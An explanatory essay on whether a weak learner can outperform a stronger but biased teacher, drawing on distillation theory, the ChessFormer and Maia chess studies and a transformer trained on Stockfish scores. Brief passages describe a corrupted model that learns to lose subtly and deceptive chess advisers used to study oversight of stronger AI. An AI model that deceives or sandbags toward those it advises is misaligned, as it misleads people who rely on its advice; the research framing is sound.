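# Can a weaker model learn from a stronger but biased teacher?

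## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Many machine-learning systems learn by reproducing the answers of a more capable source. A chess program can learn from the games of masters, and a small language model can learn from the outputs of a large one. The learner, or student, is the system being trained. The expert, or teacher, is the source of its training answers, which researchers call labels. A bias is a pattern in the expert's mistakes, where the expert goes wrong in the same way whenever the same kind of case comes up. The question is when a weaker learner gains from a teacher that is better overall but biased, when it ends up better than the teacher, and when it just picks up the teacher's mistakes.

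A beginner chess program might train on a million moves by a master who beats almost everyone but wrongly believes that a bishop is always worth more than a knight. In blocked positions, where pawns hem the bishop in but a knight can jump over them, the master refuses to trade bishop for knight even when the trade would win. The program would almost certainly get stronger by learning from the master's other moves, but it would also learn to refuse the trade. Another million moves by the same master would only make it refuse more reliably. To overtake the master, the program would need something to correct this error in blocked positions, such as the results of the games, its own calculation, or the moves of players who don't share the master's belief.

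### Two arrangements with one name

The phrase "weak-to-strong" can be confusing here because most researchers use it for the reverse arrangement, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models label data for much larger ones, as a stand-in for humans who must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the strong student outperforms its weak teacher. Li and Cai (2026) define the term the same way in *Accuracy Is Not Value*.

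In the chess example, the learner is weak and the expert is strong. Engineers call teaching in this direction "strong-to-weak distillation". *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses the term for a language model with 30 billion parameters teaching models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion. The term applies whether or not the teacher is biased.

The direction matters because it changes how much the student already knows. Burns and colleagues hope that a strong student already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that the weak teacher only has to draw it out. A beginner knows less about bishops than the master does, and so cannot recognise the master's mistake about them from prior knowledge.

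"Stronger" also needs a stated measure. Lu and Liu (2026) point out in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that a teacher can be larger than its student but have trained on less text, making it stronger by one measure and weaker by another. In chess and Go, the measure is playing strength.

### Random and systematic error

The alignment researcher Jérémy Scheurer sketched a chess experiment on almost exactly this question. A strong chess model is copied and the copy is corrupted. A weaker model then plays against itself, asking the corrupted copy for the ideal move as it goes, and trains on the resulting games. The experiment tests whether the weaker model can reach the strength of the uncorrupted original. Scheurer suggested several ways to corrupt the copy. In one, it proposes a random move with some fixed probability. In another, some of its moves come from a model that has learned to lose subtly,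 with moves that look harmless to a weak player and catastrophic to a strong one. Scheurer worried that the experiment might amount to "learning from a noisy signal". That is a fair description of the random moves, but the subtly losing moves are a different kind of problem, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose an expert puts a number on a position. The number has three parts:

label = truth + bias + noise

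The noise is random error. It varies from one label to the next, averages zero, and has a typical size σ (its standard deviation). The bias, b, is systematic error, the same every time the expert judges this kind of position. Now collect n independent labels and average them. The average misses the truth by b plus the average of the noise. Squaring that gives b², a cross term whose expected value is zero, and the squared average of the noise, whose expected value is σ²/n. So:

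expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.3 and σ = 1, a single label has an expected squared error of 1.09, nearly all of it from noise. With 100 labels, the error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.100, and with 10,000 it is 0.0901. The hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by only about a tenth, and more data cannot reduce it below 0.09.

The error splits in the same way for a learner that has to generalise from one case to another. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derive the exact split for a student that fits a linear regression to a teacher's labels. The student's error is a bias term that does not depend on the number of labels, plus a noise term that shrinks as labels accumulate. A student that trains on real outcomes has only the noise term. But outcomes are often noisier than an expert's opinion, so the expert can be the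 better source while data are scarce. If the outcome labels in the averaging example have no bias but twice the noise (σ = 2), the biased expert gives the smaller error up to 33 labels, after which the outcomes do.

Sudjianto and Burakov also tried this on 231,521 credit card complaints, where the task was to predict whether the customer would get money back. A student that learned from a teacher model's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while a student that learned from the actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower. Their analysis also implies that measuring how closely the student agrees with the teacher doesn't help detect the bias, since a student that has absorbed the bias agrees very well.

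Something similar happens with language models, at least in the reverse case, where the student is larger than the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that such a student outperformed its teacher only when it had a limited amount of the teacher's output to learn from. With enough output, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. The study does not explain why the student could outperform its teacher.

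Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what one averages over. The chess master's fondness for bishops is systematic within that master's games. Averaging over a thousand players with different quirks may cancel it, but will not cancel a misjudgement they all share.

The other qualification is that the learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's error. Li and Cai analyse linear learners and show that only the part of a teacher's error that the student can represent passes to it. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can express the large errors. Sudjianto and Burakov add that the part the student cannot express becomes extra noise in its labels, which more data will average away. A crude learner therefore happens to have some protection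 against subtle errors, but none against a rule as simple as "keep the bishop".

### Three standards of success

A learner can "gain" from an expert in more than one sense. The most modest is that it does better than it did before, or than it would have done without the expert. Lu and Liu measure gain this way, comparing each student with the same model after ordinary training on text. Their main student, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved under most of the 24 teachers they tried, including some weaker than itself, as long as it also kept learning from the real text. A stronger teacher did not always help more. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments), raised average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while a teacher almost five times larger, trained on the same number of tokens, raised it by 2.8%.

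A harder standard is the best performance the student's capacity allows. Burns and colleagues estimate this by training the student on correct answers, and call the result the strong ceiling. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, define it mathematically as the best predictor in the class of functions available to the student. Another standard, used in the chess study *Transcendence* (2024), is to outperform the expert.

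A learner can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Suppose the expert solves 80% of a set of chess puzzles and the learner starts at 30%. A small network that could never get past 60% might reach 59% when trained on the expert's labels. It has improved by 29 points and is close to its own limit, but it is still 21 points below the expert. A large network that could reach 95% when trained on correct solutions might stop at 80% because it copied the expert's mistakes too. If it reaches 85%, it has beaten the expert but is still ten points below what it could achieve.

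A learner that starts below the expert and finishes above it must have improved. When the student is stronger than its teacher, however, it can get worse during training and still outscore the teacher, so outscoring the teacher doesn't show that the student improved. Similarly, Li and Cai prove that for students with several weak teachers, none of these three results implies another: beating the combined labels the student trained on, beating the best single teacher, and matching a student trained on correct labels.

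### Imitation, distillation and advice

Imitation means training the learner to reproduce the expert's outputs, so it is odd to expect the learner to outperform the expert. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the method is not generally intended to achieve this. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner that doesn't account for an expert's flaws repeats them, and that even perfect imitation leaves it no better than the demonstrations.

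Distillation is imitation in which the expert is itself a model. A model can give the student a probability for each possible answer (a soft label) instead of a single answer (a hard label). *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a cat. The hard label is "cat". A soft label might be 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit, from which the student also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox. In chess, the hard label is the move the expert played, and the soft label is the expert's policy, the probability it gives to each possible move in the position.

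The standard training objective is the sum of two penalties. One grows as the student mispredicts the labels in the data, and the other grows as its probabilities depart from the teacher's. A weight on the second penalty controls how closely the student follows the teacher. Fang and colleagues argue that this weight should ideally vary from case to case and be lower where the teacher is unreliable. This is sensible but assumes someone can tell where the teacher is unreliable. One way to tell is to use a trusted label, meaning a correct answer that does not come from the teacher, such as the result of a game or a verified solution to a puzzle.

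Students do not copy their teachers perfectly, and that sometimes helps them. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found across more than twenty image and language settings that students typically exaggerate their teachers' confidence, often becoming even less sure where the teacher was unsure. A student can outperform its teacher even when they share the same architecture. Their explanation is that ordinary training learns the dominant patterns in the data first, and distillation strengthens that tendency, which filters out some of the detail that does not generalise. By the same reasoning, a bias that forms a dominant pattern in the labels would be among the first things the student learns. Yamamoto and Wainwright similarly argue that a teacher can smooth out noise in the original data, so that its student does better than one trained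 on the raw data, but that a student trained to match the teacher directly also learns its systematic errors, even when data are abundant. Their remedy is to use the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead of to supply its answers.

An expert who supplies labels influences the learner only during training, whereas an adviser makes suggestions during the game. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues propose chess advisers, some honest and some deceptive, whose client does not know which kind is advising it. An advised player can weigh each suggestion and reject the ones that look wrong, which a program already trained on a million labels cannot do. But the player may score better with an adviser without learning anything, and be a beginner again when the adviser leaves.

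### Why games, and what they leave out

Chess and Go suit the question because strength in them is measurable. The usual scale is the Elo rating, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts one point and a draw half. For a player rated D points above the opponent,

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 90-point lead gives about 0.63 points per game, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. FIDE, the international chess federation, calls the formula a close approximation in *Some comments on the Rating system* and uses a printed table instead. The current table (FIDE, 2023) gives 0.62 for a 90-point lead. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating from one pool of players is a poor guide to strength in another.

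A rating also averages over whole games, so it can easily miss narrow faults. Suppose the master loses half a point in one game out of twenty because of the prejudice about bishops. The master then scores 0.475 per game instead of 0.5 against an otherwise equal opponent, a deficit of about 17 Elo points. If there are no draws, it would take around 1,600 games to distinguish that deficit from luck at the usual level of two standard errors. Testing a learner directly on blocked positions is a better way to find out whether it has inherited the prejudice.

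Games offer a way to do that. A program's static evaluation is its score for a position before any looking ahead. Search is looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. If the static evaluation favours a position but a deep search finds a forced loss, the search has shown that the evaluation was wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. This check is limited because a search that stops before the end of the game must score its final positions with the same static evaluation. In a blocked position where little changes for thirty moves, a shallow search may well repeat the original mistake.

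Experimenters can also bias a teacher on purpose, for instance by setting a bishop's value at five pawns instead of about three. They then know where the labels will be wrong and can check the learner for the same error. Outside such experiments the bias is usually unknown, which is why Burns and colleagues describe their own problem as a particularly difficult case of learning from biased data.

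Every finished game of chess has a result that both sides accept, and results are easy to produce. A chess program can even drop its teacher and learn from the results of games against itself, so games may make it look easier to escape a biased expert than it is elsewhere. Real tasks seldom have such clear results. A court may not test a lawyer's opinion for years, and most opinions never reach court. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no correct answers to train or test on for tasks beyond human judgement, though they used such answers in their experiments to measure the results.

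## A chess model that outplays every player it learned from

A program that learns chess only by imitating players rated below 1000 can end up playing at about 1450. *Transcendence* introduces these programs, called ChessFormer, and explains when imitation can produce a better player than anyone it imitates. The teacher is a crowd of ordinary players. The learner starts out weaker than any of them, without knowing the rules, and gets no help from anyone stronger than they are.

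### How the team trained and rated the models

Each ChessFormer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million adjustable parameters. The training games came from the public database of Lichess, a free chess site, which has about a billion games for January to October 2023. The researchers chose a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, removed the games of players rated above it, and trained a model on the rest.

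The models learned chess from games written as text in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end. Their only task was to predict each character, including those in the result, from the ones before it. They were given no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for winning.

To rate a model, the team had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 100 games at each of three reduced strengths (Lichess levels 1, 3 and 5). A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The team had first rated these Stockfish levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players. The models' ratings are therefore on the Lichess scale, which uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo, but they are based on games between programs.

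### Why plain imitation cannot beat the best expert

A learner achieves what the team calls "transcendence" when it scores higher than the best single expert in its training data. The team gives every move in every position a reward, such as the chance of winning after playing it, and a player's score is its average reward over a set of test positions.

The paper's first proposition is that plain imitation never achieves this. Suppose there are k experts, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator gives each move the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If it then picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it does exactly as well as someone who chooses an expert at random for each move and copies that expert. So:

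learner's score = (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert k) / k ≤ score of the best expert

The learner's performance is an average of the experts' performance, so it cannot be better than the best expert's. It can match the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

The way around this is to change how the model picks from its predictions. Temperature, written τ, is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all to add up to one. At τ = 1, nothing changes. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 0.5, the rule squares them, and after rescaling they are 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At τ = 0.001, the model picks the first move practically every time. (The paper's proofs use a slightly different formula that has the same effect at very low temperatures.)

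Always picking the most likely move amounts to a vote among the experts. In a thought experiment from a blog post on *Transcendence*, a complete beginner called Ben plays in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players who shout suggestions. Each of them may blunder several times in a game, but usually not at the same moment as most of the others. If Ben always picks the move that the most players shout, he plays better than any one of them.

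The second proposition is that, at low enough temperatures, the model beats the best expert exactly when this vote does. The next two propositions describe situations where the vote beats the best expert.

The third proposition has just one expert, who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the expert plays at random 90% of the time. The best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 13%, and every other move has 3%. With enough games to learn from, a learner that always picks the most likely move plays perfectly, even though the expert plays the best move only 13% of the time.

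The fourth proposition concerns experts with different strengths. Suppose there are ten kinds of position, all equally common, and ten experts, each of whom plays perfectly in a different kind and at random in the others. In every position, one expert knows the best move and nine guess, so the best move again gets 13% of the vote and each other move gets 3%. The vote therefore always picks the best move, although each expert alone finds it only 13% of the time.

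Both results depend on the wrong moves being scattered enough that none gets more votes than the right one. ChessFormer also only approximates a vote, because it writes one character at a time. If 35% of players would play the pawn move e4 and 45% would move a knight, but to several different squares, the most likely first character is "N", for knight. The model then plays a knight move even though e4 is the most popular single move. Almost every position after about the fifteenth move is also unique, so the model has to infer what players would do from similar positions, and the vote is taken across those.

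### What happened in the games

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 and 1500, respectively. By the Elo formula, a 450-point lead gives an expected score of about 93%, so ChessFormer 1000 should easily beat the best players in its training data. Both models passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the first proposition predicts. The third model, with a cap of 1500, was no better than the best players in its training data.

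To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used the full Stockfish program to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature moves raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.80% to 39.95%. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, and in some of them it was over five points. This fits the idea that a weak player makes reasonable moves until a serious blunder at a critical moment. If different weak players blunder at different moments, the vote avoids most of the blunders.

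It does not produce a strong player, though. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. Some of the other moves were no doubt just as good, but the model was still more likely to lose than to win against Stockfish level 1.

The team tried the idea in two other settings. In the first, an artificial classification task, five experts labelled 10,000 examples, each using its own randomly distorted copy of the correct rule. The learner beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This is a fair test of the theory, but the distortions were independent by design, so the experts shared no bias. In the second, existing language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. That supports using a low temperature, but the test didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they learned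 from.

### Why the third model failed

The researchers blame a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, so removing the slips raises the level of play to 1500. The gap between 1500 and 2000 comes from missing knowledge rather than random slips, and a vote among 1500-rated players will not supply knowledge that none of them has.

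For evidence, they measured how much players disagree. They sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions that occurred more than 100 times, around 3,000 per dataset. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the moves played, which is zero if everyone plays the same move and highest if every legal move is equally popular. Average entropy was highest in the dataset capped at 1000 and lowest in the one capped at 1500, as their explanation requires.

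This is weak support. It compares only three datasets, and positions that recur a hundred times come from openings, the start of the middlegame and endings, so it leaves out much of the play where games are decided. Stronger players may also disagree less simply because more of them find the right move. Another possible explanation is that a rating near 1500, where all three models finished, is about as far as a model of this size can get while playing from text alone.

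A larger model gives some independent evidence that voting stops helping at higher levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a 355-million-parameter model that learned from 91 million games by players of all strengths and can imitate a chosen rating. When Allie imitated 2500-rated players and sampled at temperature 1, it performed at a level of 2136 against humans rated 2500. Always playing the likeliest move raised this to 2260, still 240 points short of the players it was imitating. Adding a modest search, which did more work in positions where a human would think longer, raised it to 2528. The search judged positions using an estimate that Allie had learned from game results, which provided a source of correction beyond the imitated moves.

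### When most of the votes are wrong

A simple example shows what the vote does to a bias. Suppose an expert plays the right move 60% of the time in 70% of positions, the ordinary ones. In the other 30%, it has a bad habit: it plays one particular wrong move 60% of the time and the right move 40% of the time. Its overall score is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A learner that always picks the likeliest move is right in every ordinary position and wrong in every biased one, so its score is

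0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

| | Ordinary positions | Biased positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Learner at temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Learner at temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 58% |
| Learner that always picks the likeliest move | 100% | 0% | 70% |

(The row for temperature 0.5 assumes that each position has only two plausible moves.)

The learner beats its expert by 16 points, which counts as transcendence. But in the biased positions, where the expert finds the right move two times out of five, the learner always makes the expert's usual mistake.

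With these percentages, the learner plays the right move more often than the expert as long as fewer than half the positions are biased. But if a mistake in a biased position does more than 2⅓ times as much damage as one in an ordinary position, the learner's mistakes still do more total damage than the expert's. That could easily happen in chess, where a single blunder can decide a game. An opponent who knew about the bad habit could also steer the game into biased positions.

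Entropy is also a poor guide to whether voting will work, because it measures how much players disagree, whether or not the majority is right. If every position in the example has two plausible moves, the votes split 60 to 40 in both the ordinary positions and the biased ones, so the entropy is identical.

Replacing the single expert with a crowd changes nothing if the crowd has the same habit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for voters who share some influence, such as the same training. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the proportion of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example that proportion is 30%, so the learner's accuracy stops at 70%. This happens even though the correlation between two votes, across all the positions in the example, is only about 0.03. By the paper's formula, the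 share of votes for the right move varies at least as much as it would with about 30 independent voters, however large the crowd.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models answered questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

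### How many chess mistakes are shared

How well voting works in chess depends on how many mistakes are individual slips and how many are shared by many players. Maia offers some evidence because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) designed it to reproduce human mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, they trained nine neural networks to predict the next human move, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million Lichess games each. They left out search because it made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Each network was best at predicting players near its own band, with 51% to 53% accuracy. Versions of Stockfish with limited search depth matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and at every depth they matched strong players more often than weak ones.

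Weak players' mistakes are partly predictable. When a human makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, points out that weak players might instead have been good players who make more random blunders. Nobody could then have predicted their mistakes, and there would have been no 1100-rated style for a model to learn.

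Maia predicts the move it considers most likely, so a majority vote would keep the blunders Maia predicts and replace the rest with other moves, though not always good ones. As a rough estimate, voting among players of the same level would remove up to three quarters of their worst mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, gives an example of a mistake that a vote would keep. The mistake is a tempting pawn move (b6) that the Maia models predict players will stop choosing at a rating of around 1500. A vote among 1200-rated players picks this wrong move, as in the biased positions of the worked example.

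Later work has found more regularity in human play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a different model from ChessFormer, predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia predicts 51.6%. Some of the variation that Maia could not predict was therefore not random. The figure covers both good and bad moves, so it does not show how much of the extra regularity is in the mistakes.

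Maia's makers wanted it to play like a human, but it plays better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare the lowest-rated version to a committee of 1100-rated players, which averages out individual mistakes but still makes a lot of human-like blunders. This version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 but reached a rating of about 1500, which gave the Harvard team the idea for ChessFormer. Maia and ChessFormer at low temperature both choose the most likely human move, so it makes sense that they get stronger by avoiding individual slips but still make the popular mistakes.

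### Other ways to outperform the experts

Some of the same researchers addressed shared mistakes in a later study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They call the effect of voting "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a learner can outperform its experts. In skill selection, the learner takes each answer from the experts who know that subject. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

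To test these, they built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had others wrong. They turned the experts' beliefs into short paragraphs and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on them. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made its own random errors about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

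The first proposition of *Transcendence* assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any given case. Skill selection drops that assumption. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each get everything right in their own field and everything wrong in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. If both write about everything equally often, a learner that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 50%. But if each writes only about their own field, the learner scores 100%. Abreu and colleagues prove that a learner imitating two experts at temperature 1 can beat both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question also writes more about it.

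The same thing could keep a chess learner from copying a common mistake. Suppose nine players out of ten find the right move in blocked positions 35% of the time, and the tenth, a specialist, finds it 90% of the time. If all of them reach such positions equally often, the right move makes up about 40% of the data, and a learner that follows the majority gets it wrong. But specialists may well choose openings that lead to blocked positions. If the specialist reaches them six times as often as each of the others, the right move makes up 57% of the data, and the learner chooses it.

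In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts wrote less about subjects they didn't know. The researchers present this as an answer to shared misconceptions, but they seem to have generated each expert's false beliefs separately. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a model can combine specialists' knowledge than of whether it can overcome a false belief that most people hold.

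Skill generalization proved harder. Each test question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of someone's employer when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows the birthplace. A larger model, with a billion parameters, answered 34% of these questions correctly after training on 80,000 two-step questions that single experts could answer. Simple guessing strategies got 20%. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The experts never wrote anything false, so the test doesn't show whether a learner can combine knowledge correctly when some of it is biased.

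If the data record who supplied each answer, a learner can also estimate which sources to trust. *REALM* (2026) does this while training a language model on labels from several annotators. Its advantage over ordinary training was largest when one reliable annotator was combined with two whose labels were nearly random, and it remained when the errors were systematic. The method can identify unreliable annotators because their labels are worse in general. In chess, it could help a model avoid a bad habit confined to weaker players, but not a mistake that the most reliable players also make.

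There is some evidence that a model can imitate a mistake even when it has the information needed to avoid it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines a chess transformer that imitates players at different skill levels. The study retrained only the model's last step, which turns its internal representation of a position into a choice of move. This closed most of the gap between its weak and strong play on particular chess ideas, such as responding to a threat against a piece. The model may have gained the relevant knowledge from the strong players it also imitates, so a model like ChessFormer 1000 might have less of it to recover. The improvement was specific to the idea used in the retraining, so correcting several shared mistakes this way would take separate training for each.

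## A transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements

ChessFormer improved on its teachers by not repeating their individual mistakes. That is much harder for a learner whose only teacher is a strong chess engine, because the engine makes few mistakes. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested how close a transformer that chooses its moves without search can get to its teacher, Stockfish 16, which plays far better than any human. They released their labelled positions as ChessBench.

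### How Stockfish's scores became training targets

The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish scored every position and every legal move in it, spending 50 milliseconds on each score. A position has about 30 legal moves, so this produced 15.3 billion move values and took about 24 years of engine time.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted them to win percentages with a formula that Lichess uses:

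win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A lead of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and a lead of three pawns becomes 75%. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the team set the value to 100%.

They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide. The model learned to predict which bin a move's value falls into. The training target also gave some weight to neighbouring bins, so predicting a nearby bin was penalised less than predicting a distant one.

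The model takes a text description of the position and one legal move, and gives a probability for each bin. The average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities, is its estimate of the win percentage after that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It never works through the opponent's replies, so the estimates can account for them only through patterns the model learned from Stockfish's scores.

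The largest model has 270 million parameters. It could not have solved many of the puzzles in its main test from memory, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions also appeared in its training data.

### How strong the learner became

The 270-million-parameter model played 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess and reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, the hardest of which was rated 2867.

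Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: humans resign lost games that a program would play on, humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, pointing out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

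When the model's five best moves all had estimates above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish. If Stockfish's estimates were also above 99%, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. Without this help, the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions and failed to win.

The team also ran a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same idea. Both have a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions. They normally use these networks to guide a search but can also play without one.

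| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela, 400 search steps | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| **Transformer, 270 million parameters** | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
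| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

The learner finished 412 points below its teacher. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in every twelve games against it.

### Which labels carry the most signal

Stockfish's analysis can supply three kinds of label: the value of each move, the value of the position, or just the best move. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small, 9-million-parameter model on each kind. The model that learned position values played by scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the worst score for the opponent. The model that learned best moves played the move it predicted Stockfish was most likely to choose.

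| Label | Puzzles solved | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The model trained on move values did best when all three models learned from the same million games, but those games supply 1.6 billion move values and only about 55 million of each of the other two kinds of label. When each model had 40 million labels, the models trained on move values and position values were equally good, and the model trained on chosen moves was still about 250 points behind.

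A label that contains only Stockfish's chosen move leaves out much of what Stockfish found. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves win percentages of 62%, 61% and 15%. Only the first move is labelled correct, and the other two count as equally wrong, although one is nearly as good and the other is a blunder. If two moves tie for best, the choice between them is arbitrary. Producing each label also takes a lot of computation, because the team had to score every legal move to find the best one. The researchers suspect that training on a probability for every move (a soft label) instead of a single move (a hard label) would largely close the gap.

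The 250 points probably overstate the difference in signal, because the two value models examine every legal move before playing, while the third model chooses in a single step. Examining every move helps on its own. Leela gained 126 points and AlphaZero 215 by playing with the value network instead of the policy network.

### Where the remaining errors come from

The learner copied few, if any, of its puzzle failures from Stockfish. It failed 4.6% of the puzzles and Stockfish failed 0.2%, so Stockfish solved at least 95% of the puzzles that the learner failed. But a puzzle has a clear solution that an engine finds quickly, so this is weak evidence about quiet positions, where Stockfish's own judgement is more likely to be wrong.

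**The learner's capacity.** Strong human players who studied the model's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, it took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. Such blunders are more likely because the model picks the move with the highest estimate, out of perhaps 30. Suppose a position has one good move and 29 bad ones, and the model has a 1% chance of overrating each bad move enough to prefer it to the good one. If these errors are independent, the chance that it plays a bad move is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. This may also be why the human players described its style as optimistic.

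Larger networks play better, but the gains shrink as they grow. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points in the tournament, while doubling the size from there added only 40. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) tested the same models against a weakened version of Stockfish, and the 136-million-parameter model did better than the larger one.

A network also has a fixed number of layers, while a search can continue for as long as the position requires. Miłosz and colleagues measured the effect on one of Leela's networks playing without search. It solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 98.8% with a checkmate in two and 58.0% with a checkmate in five. The extra chances for error in longer puzzles explain only a little of the drop. If the network had been as reliable per move as it was in the two-move puzzles, it would have solved about 97% of the five-move ones.

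The 9-million-parameter model also played worse from unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

The labels contained errors, partly because Stockfish had only 50 milliseconds for each move, whether or not the move was promising. When it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total, it could spend more of that time on promising moves and played 224 points better. It also kept its stored calculations from one move to the next, so its scores were less accurate for the moves it considered first. This error was systematic if the moves always came in the same order.

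Stockfish's scores can depend on how far ahead it searches. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that Stockfish's highest score for a starting position was about 1.16 pawns when it looked 15 half-moves ahead and 0.79 pawns when it looked 40 ahead. On ChessBench's win-percentage scale, that is a fall from 60.5% to 57.2%, or about four bins.

However, better labels made no clear difference to the small model. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish two, four and ten times as long per score, the model solved 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% at the original time. The test had only 1,000 puzzles, so these differences could easily be chance. The small model was probably too limited to benefit, and a larger one might gain more.

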